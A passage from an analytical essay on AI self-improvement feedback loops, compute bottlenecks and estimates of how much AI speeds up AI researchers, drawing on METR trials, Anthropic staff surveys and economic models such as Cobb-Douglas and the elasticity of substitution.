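| above 0.83 | above 1 | no steady rate, growth runs away |

Growth runs away only if the loop gain exceeds a threshold of 1, but it rises well before that point. At *φ* = 0.1 the effect would be too small to distinguish from noise on any benchmark, but at *φ* = 0.5 software progress is two and a half times as fast. If the loop gain rises gradually, measurable acceleration will therefore precede a takeoff through feedback.

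The human tasks can prevent a gradual rise, however. Under Amdahl's law, once AI is much faster than people, speeding it up further hardly helps, because the project is waiting for people. With 90% of the work automated and AI 100 times as fast, a 1% improvement in AI speed adds only about 0.08% to the speed of research, so *φ* is 0.08 and the loop gain is about 0.1. If AI then takes over the last 10%, *φ* goes to 1 and the loop gain would jump to 1.2, which is enough for a runaway, without passing through the values in between.

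This is the best case for a takeoff whose feedback gives no warning, but even here the trend isn't flat, because earlier automation has already made research nine times as fast. Observers would see a large speedup, perhaps one that was leveling off, and might wrongly conclude that the acceleration was ending.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team completed in Chicago in December 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which released more neutrons, and as the pile grew, more of these split other atoms. While each neutron led to fewer than one successor on average, every chain reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky's lesson is that adding a little more of the same material, with no new physics, turned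 a reaction that died out into one that kept growing.

Fermi was not surprised when his nuclear pile became critical, because his team had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict the layer at which it would happen. Below the critical point, stray neutrons still set off short chains. The steady number of neutrons is then proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the average number of successors per neutron, and the same formula applies to software growth under feedback. The comparison therefore supports both the claim that a threshold exists and the expectation of measurable signs before it is reached.

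Feedback is harder to measure in AI research than it was in Fermi's pile. The pile's layers were much alike, and it didn't change while the team took readings. In AI, budgets, chips and methods all change while the feedback loop strengthens, so a faster trend may have nothing to do with feedback. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop, and that researchers should measure the strength of the feedback itself.

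Burtsev also shows how a loop could pass the critical point unnoticed. In his model, an improvement in AI speeds up research only after a delay, and amplification just above the critical point is very slow. With his starting values, a six-month delay and a loop gain of 1.2, the effect of a small extra improvement would take about 44 years to double. Those values assume slow progress, with human-level AI arriving in 2050 if there is no feedback. If progress were ten times faster, the doubling would still take about six years.

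This supports a sudden takeoff less than it may seem to. A loop slightly above the critical point is hard to notice because its effect is still small. For a flat trend to turn into an explosion within months, the loop gain must climb far above 1 in that time. Even then, an improvement has to be built into a successor system before it can help again. In Burtsev's model, the effect of research effort can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the loop gain, however much effort is applied. With a loop gain of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect doubles at most every six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about infinite growth, which can't occur in a finite time unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero.

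Companies also learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. A measurement inside one company could therefore miss a threshold that the industry as a whole had crossed.

### How strong the loop is now

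*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop gain into three factors that companies could in principle measure: the return to research, the extra research that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better software. If their product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even without growth in staff or computing power.

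The return to research is assumed to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data suggest that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. With these two values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

To see how close AI has come, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9% per point, or a loop gain of about 0.56. By the formula for steady growth, feedback of this strength would make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, once growth settled. Cunningham and colleagues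 think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value should be lower.

Naam is more sceptical and concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so it has the same main simplifications. That model treats capability as a single number and can estimate the present loop only from past averages. A loop five to ten times too weak has a gain of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two factors stay the same, each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, and the 16 points together make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times.

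Naam's lower figure may well be closer to the truth, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it further weakens his use of the flat trend as evidence, because a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2 speeds up software progress by only 11% to 25%, too little to detect reliably in benchmark data.

The other factors are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of a tripling would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7% per point, below their own estimate of 9%. The data are rough enough that the loop could be on either side of the critical point. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before,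 the return to research is lower than it looks, and the loop is weaker.

Two of the paper's writers urged caution in their research note for METR, before Naam's essay appeared. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Smith, introducing Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

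The more important objection to Naam is that the loop seems to be strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a figure averaged over the past two years may understate how much the next ECI point would raise it. To reach the threshold from a gain of 0.15, the loop would have to become almost seven times as strong, a large increase for one or two generations of models, whereas from 0.56 it would have to not quite double.

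Other feedback loops add to the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback between fields of research and from higher economic output to research budgets. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. So a software loop too weak to cause runaway growth on its own could still contribute to it, though this would take years, and revenue and investment would visibly grow along the way.

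### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert names three things a runaway needs. AI must be able to keep building its successors, each generation must improve more than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, so he predicts roughly linear progress even though AI does improve itself.

Lambert's first example is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at lowering a single error score, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

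A model in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how this could stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose a system needs two kinds of algorithm, and AI can improve only one. As that one becomes more efficient, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, and further improvements to the first stop helping. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms instead of tasks. Growth speeds up, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other kind as well. AI can therefore cause a visible acceleration that doesn't lead to a takeoff.

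Lambert also appeals to Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, because *r* already accounts for diminishing returns among human inventors, and the number of human inventors didn't grow with each invention.

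His claim that more agents bring more repetition is stronger. Trammell (2026) develops a similar point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and recombine the results. Copies of one model share biases, and some experiments have to wait for others. An estimate of *r* above 1 therefore doesn't settle whether growth will keep accelerating. If methods for coordinating AI researchers improve too slowly, full automation could raise the growth rate once, after which it would stay constant.

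Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. He also expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because AI researchers can share code and results without years of training. That would make the transition more sudden at first, even if coordination limits it later.

Friction lowers the loop gain, but the size of the reduction can change. Suppose the gain would be 1.5 without losses. If 60% of each improvement remains after losses, the actual gain is 0.9 and progress doesn't run away. If better tools raise that share to 70%, the gain is 1.05 and progress does run away. Lambert's argument therefore depends on losses growing at least as fast as AI gets better at avoiding them. That is plausible for organisations that run thousands of agents, but he supports it with experience from training models, not with measurements.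 Companies also have strong reasons to reduce the losses.

### When a flat trend stops being excusable

While AI does less than about half of the research, someone who expects a fast takeoff can reasonably attribute a flat trend to the tasks humans still do. Automating half the work speeds up research labour by at most a factor of two. Software progress speeds up by less because compute for experiments is limited, and a rough way to allow for this is to take the square root, which gives about 1.4. If software accounts for half of AI progress, capabilities then improve only about 1.2 times as fast, which is easy to miss.

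The same calculation gives a progress speedup of 1.5 when AI does three-quarters of the work and about two when it does nine-tenths. These shares must count the whole research process, including checking AI's output. At nine-tenths, partial automation would no longer explain a flat trend. Either AI would be doing less than it seemed, perhaps because of time spent on review, or researchers' labour would matter much less to AI progress than a fast takeoff requires.

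The feedback loop is a weaker explanation for the missing acceleration. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the growth of software, so a trend that stays flat for long enough implies that the gain has been well below that, perhaps under 0.3. This is compatible with a fast takeoff only if the gain then more than triples quickly. That would most likely happen if AI took over the last human tasks at the same time, but a company that close to full automation should already have been moving much faster than before.

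## Compute bottlenecks and the gap between faster researchers and faster progress

AI could already be making researchers much faster without much change in measured progress, because researchers have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips. If experiments are already waiting for compute, writing code faster only adds to the backlog. When AI researchers considered a future with abundant AI labour for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

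Anthropic gave a similar reason in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model). It estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because "promising ideas need to be de-risked at scale", meaning researchers must test them in large training runs.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

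Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, calculated in November 2026 how large the gap between the two speedups might be. She started from the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and worked back to the labour speedup that could have caused that doubling.

Software is only one source of progress, so software progress must speed up by more than total progress does. If software normally supplies half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double total growth (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If software supplies two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

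Labour, in turn, is only one input to software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and combines them with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.5</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.5</sup>

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of software progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only the square root of two, about 1.4. To make software progress two to three times as fast with the same chips, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.

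The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour speedup needed after several months of this may be about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

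A labour speedup that stops growing therefore causes only a temporary acceleration. If AI makes researchers four times as fast and then stops improving, the pace of software progress doubles at first. But if software efficiency had been tripling every year, and each doubling of research input yields one doubling of software (an *r* of 1), progress is only 1.2 times its old pace a year later. Eventually it returns to its old pace, with software efficiency twice what it would have been, which would look like a small step on a graph rather than a steeper line.

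### The calculation in reverse

Testing the missing-acceleration argument requires starting from a labour speedup and calculating the trend it should produce. The table assumes that software supplies half of progress, that the labour exponent is 0.5, and that training compute and experiment compute grow as before. It also assumes that time horizons initially double every seven months, and that this rate rises in proportion to the pace of overall progress. It does not account for easy ideas running out.

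| Labour speedup | Software progress | All AI progress | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

If AI makes researchers 20% faster, time horizons after a year are only about 6% longer than they would have been, a difference too small for any existing test to detect. Even if researchers work twice as fast, the time it takes horizons to double falls by little more than a month. If they work ten times as fast, the doubling time halves, which should be visible within a year or so.

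These results depend heavily on the labour exponent, for which there is little evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses 0.55 and assumes that software supplies two-thirds of progress. A fourfold labour speedup then makes progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes a labour speedup of about 5.3 times. The same essay describes exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Doubling the rate would take a labour speedup of about 21 times with an exponent of 0.3, or about 3.7 times with 0.7.

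Anthropic's own conversion of productivity gains into progress was far more conservative. According to Redwood Research, the system card said that doubling progress would require an uplift roughly ten times the observed fourfold gain, or about 40-fold. If software is half of progress, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.3, and a fourfold labour speedup would make progress less than 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research is very sceptical of the figure and asks Anthropic to publish the model behind it. Until companies publish such models, a reported productivity gain is a poor guide to how much acceleration to expect.

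People disagree partly because they are trying to double different things. Kwa (2026) estimates that a labour speedup of about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development, which leaves out growth in training compute. Kwa also notes that compute is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, that alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, so the bottleneck is not fixed. In the past, though, the pace of progress stayed roughly steady despite such growth, because ideas were getting harder to find.

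### How well labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula puts no upper limit on the speed of software progress, so under it, enough labour could make progress a thousand times as fast on today's chips. Critics of the intelligence explosion think that beyond some point, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will then use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the inputs are like taxis and drivers, where extra drivers are useless without extra cars. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case where σ is 1.

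With equal weights and a fixed amount of experiment compute, a labour speedup of *L* gives

pace of software progress = (½ + ½ × *L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace then approaches a ceiling that no number of AI researchers can exceed.

| σ | Labour speedup of 2 | Labour speedup of 10 | Labour speedup of 1,000 | Ceiling |
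|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

While AI gives researchers only modest help, σ has little effect on the pace of software progress. Doubling researchers' speed multiplies that pace by 1.3 to 1.5 in every row, so a trend from such a period contains almost no information about σ. At a labour speedup of 1,000, which full automation might bring, the multiplier ranges from 1.4 to 330 across the rows.

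### The estimates so far

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how far companies shifted from people to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

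The answer was 2.58. Compute prices had fallen steeply, and companies had responded by using far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace employees.

But bigger models may also need bigger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs had grown so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers would be useless without also running more of these large experiments.

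The two versions put the same companies at nearly opposite ends of the table. The second is especially weak because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure also looks doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The estimates of σ would change if the true ratio shifted over the decade, but not if it stayed constant at a value other than one-third.

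Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

The best test would be for a company to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each of its teams gets. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

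### Why a bottleneck cuts both ways

Chips would still be scarce if AI research were fully automated. If ten times the labour achieves little today because the chips are already in use, a thousand times the labour may achieve little more.

Suppose AI already makes researchers ten times as fast, but overall progress has sped up by a factor of at most 1.2, which might go unnoticed. If software accounts for half of progress, software is improving at most 1.4 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, this requires a σ of about one-third, which also caps the software speedup at about 1.4, so even unlimited numbers of perfect AI researchers would add almost nothing. Accepting both the tenfold labour speedup and the flat trend therefore means rejecting premise 1, at least until companies can build many more chips.

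A weaker bottleneck can also prevent a runaway. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software can't grow explosively on a fixed stock of chips unless each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, a runaway is possible, but the returns to research must be higher to compensate for fixed compute. With a labour exponent of 0.5, *r*, measured for labour and compute together, has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

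Forethought's median estimate of 1.2 for *r* already includes a deduction of a quarter because experiment compute would stop growing. If labour and compute matter equally and had grown equally fast, the deduction should be a half. The median would then be 0.8, and a typical software feedback loop would fade. The assumptions that let Cotra reconcile a large labour speedup with a modest change in the trend therefore also make an explosion less likely.

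A fast takeoff doesn't need unlimited growth. At σ = 0.83, a labour speedup of 1,000 makes software progress ten times as fast. If software accounted for half of AI progress before the speedup, four years of AI progress would then take about eight months. It would take 16 months at σ = 0.71 and 32 at σ = 0.5. These estimates don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

### Ways around the bottleneck

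Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a weak bottleneck. Critics had taken a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies that software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten times the current pace implausible. Researchers with unlimited help could do much more with the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, making the code more efficient and learning more from small models, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options.

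The economic estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change it by several powers of ten. And they measure the effect of adding workers without accounting for smarter ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Such guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, better researchers alone would be enough to reach the supposed ceiling.

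Another reply is that progress depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, so software progress relieves the compute shortage. This reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Forethought answers that for a decade training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of experiments the world could run at close to the size of the largest training runs has therefore fallen, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against an extreme bottleneck, but it is weaker for a single leading company, whose stock of chips may have grown faster than the world's.

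How much researchers can learn from small experiments is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas work only at scale, small tests will miss many of them, and developers would need more training compute to get the full benefit. But developers may have found such ideas because they were planning ever larger models, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different ones.

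All of these replies also raise the question of why AI isn't already getting around the bottleneck. The most plausible answer is that it has helped mainly with coding, which increases the number of experiments waiting to run, and much less with choosing which ones to run. Better choices would make each chip more productive, so the bottleneck could ease as AI's judgement improves. This may already be happening. In tests by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If AI now chooses experiments well, its limited judgement can no longer explain a flat trend.

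### A bottleneck that fits both a flat trend and a fast takeoff

Forethought thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, speeding up labour twofold makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, while speeding it up a thousandfold makes software progress 10 to 32 times as fast. The bottleneck would become severe only late in a takeoff. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

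METR's estimate for Anthropic gives some support to this range. If AI caused a doubling of overall progress, and software is half of progress, software must be improving three times as fast. With equal weights, that rules out any σ below about 0.6, which would cap the speedup below three, but it doesn't rule out the manufacturing figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though this is little evidence about speedups of 30 times or more.

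Even within Forethought's range for σ, a compute bottleneck can hide only a modest speedup in research labour. At σ = 0.83, making researchers ten times as fast would make overall progress nearly twice as fast. A flat trend is therefore easy to reconcile with a fast takeoff only if AI had made researchers at most about twice as fast when the trend was measured.

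## How much AI was actually helping researchers

Until late 2025, AI probably made researchers no more than about 1.5 times as fast. If so, premise 3 (that AI already does a substantial share of AI research) was barely true for most of the period the published trends cover, and flat trends from those years are weak evidence about a takeoff. Estimates of the speedup in 2026 range from about 1.5 to 12 times, partly because AI's help was growing quickly and partly because people were measuring different things.

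### METR's developer trials

The best evidence about early 2025 comes from a randomised trial in which AI made people slower. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about as much.

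METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
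| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped. METR believes it probably did, and that the raw results understate the benefit, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

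Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, so all ten take 78 hours instead of 100. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5% when the true saving is 22%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took, and one developer completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the trial probably missed the heaviest AI users, many of whom work at AI companies. The results are therefore better evidence that AI gave skilled programmers little help in early 2025 than of how much it helped a year later.

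METR has since tried cheaper methods, including an analysis of 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The researcher who ran the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. One reason to agree is that the figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. If those tasks would fill a tenth of somebody's week without AI, making them 13 times as fast speeds up the week's work by only 10%.

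### Speed, output and value

Much of the disagreement about 2026 comes from people using "productivity" to mean different things. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. Respondents reported about 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value.

One would expect a gap like this if AI leads people to do things they previously wouldn't have bothered with. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for an elaborate chart that would take two hours to make by hand, and gets it in five minutes, 24 times as fast. Without AI, the researcher would have made a rough sketch in ten minutes or done without, so the real saving is at most a few minutes. But an estimate of how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI would include the full two hours.

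Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes several things that a fourfold productivity gain could mean. One is the labour speedup, which is how much faster people at the company do all their work, including meetings and thinking. Another is how many extra employees would be as useful as the AI, which is a weaker claim because four times as many people get less done than the same people working four times as fast. A third is how much longer the current work would take without AI, and a fourth is the share of the work that AI does. A company could truthfully report a large number for one of these and a small number for another.

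### Estimates for Anthropic

Most public estimates concern Anthropic, which has asked its staff about productivity with each recent model. Each date below is for the model or period the estimate covers.

| Period | Speedup | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) | Survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users probably gain the most |
| November 2025 | 1.3 | Greenblatt's estimate for the same model | An outsider's judgement, made later |
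| February 2026 | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) | Survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 | Very small sample |
| April 2026 | 4 | Staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear what "productivity" meant |
| April 2026 | 1.55 | Greenblatt's estimate for the same model | Low confidence, by his own account |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | Kwa's analysis of code output | Much of the extra code may be worth little |
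| August 2026 | 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate | Reasoning not public |
| Autumn 2026 | About 12 | Informal staff reports that Cotra cites | No published method |

The answers to the February survey ranged from 1.3 to eight, though everyone was judging the same model at the same company. METR criticised such evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how poorly people judge such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which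 is the scenario that matters for the missing-acceleration argument.

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models much lower, at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. He said that 5% "doesn't register". His figure is compatible with labour speeding up 1.7 to 2 times if he meant the company's overall pace, but if he meant labour alone, he disagreed with most of his staff. Either way, he thought the help had been too small to matter until the second half of 2025.

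The fourfold figure for April is a geometric mean, which gives a few very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. A March poll of 130 staff also had a median answer of about four, though Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller. Greenblatt thinks it is much smaller. He suspects respondents mostly gave a general impression, and that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would put the labour speedup closer to 1.5 than to four. Even for research engineering, where AI helps most, he estimates only 1.75. People who have just received a new model may also think first of the tasks it has greatly sped up and overlook the slower ones that now take up most of their time.

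Developers in METR's first trial thought they were working 1.2 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the Anthropic staff's estimate of four by 1.4 gives a rough corrected figure of a little under three. The staff may not err by the same factor, since they have far more practice with AI and also more reason to think well of it.

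Greenblatt says he would change his forecast radically if the fourfold figure turned out to be right. His median estimate for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, would move from four years away to about 1.3. He also expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their forecasts if the true figure proved much lower. It is fair to let such evidence move forecasts in either direction, and so a careful measurement inside one company could settle more than another year of benchmark scores.

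The twelvefold figure is the hardest to accept as stated. Under Amdahl's law, people can be 12 times as fast only if at most a twelfth of the work, including checking, is left for them. Even if extra experiments relax this limit, a labour speedup of 12 would mean AI had taken over most of the research.

### What the code output implies

Kwa tried to avoid opinions altogether by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged (added to the company's shared code) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the other half. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, this time applied to coding and other work instead of labour and compute,

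labour speedup = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

This result barely depends on σ, which here measures how well coding can replace a researcher's other work. The table shows the results of Kwa's model for three values of σ.

| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

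If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good replacement for other work, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller coding speedup is enough. Eight times as much code therefore implies about the same labour speedup in either case. Coding speed would be a poorer guide, since an eightfold coding speedup implies a labour speedup of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of σ.

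The bigger uncertainty is how useful the extra lines are. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as long for the same functionality, real output has grown only 4.4-fold, and the labour speedup falls to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to produce code they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines, and that half of the output left after adjusting for that might have very little value. Real output would then have grown about 2.7-fold, and the labour speedup would be 1.6, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

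Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so wordier code can't explain much of it. Kwa's calculation also leaves out any help with work other than coding.

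The same formula gives a labour speedup of about 1.6 for late 2025, or 1.2 if the code was 1.8 times as long. That range includes Greenblatt's 1.3 and is well below what heavy users at Anthropic reported at the time. The range is the main reason to think premise 3 was weak before 2026, even at a company that used AI more than almost any other.

### Code and research credited to Claude

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported another widely quoted figure, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Neither number measures how much faster researchers work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, AI that instantly writes 80% of the code makes the researcher at most 1.7 times as fast. The speedup also depends on the code's quality. According to a passage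 quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026.

A newer figure covers research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI carries out. The first result, reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. If Claude had taken over that 26% and people had done everything else unaided, research labour would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from help with the work that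 people still lead.

The rise is more striking than the level, but the share started below 1%. It grew at least 26-fold in six months and can't do so again, because two more doublings would bring it to 100%.

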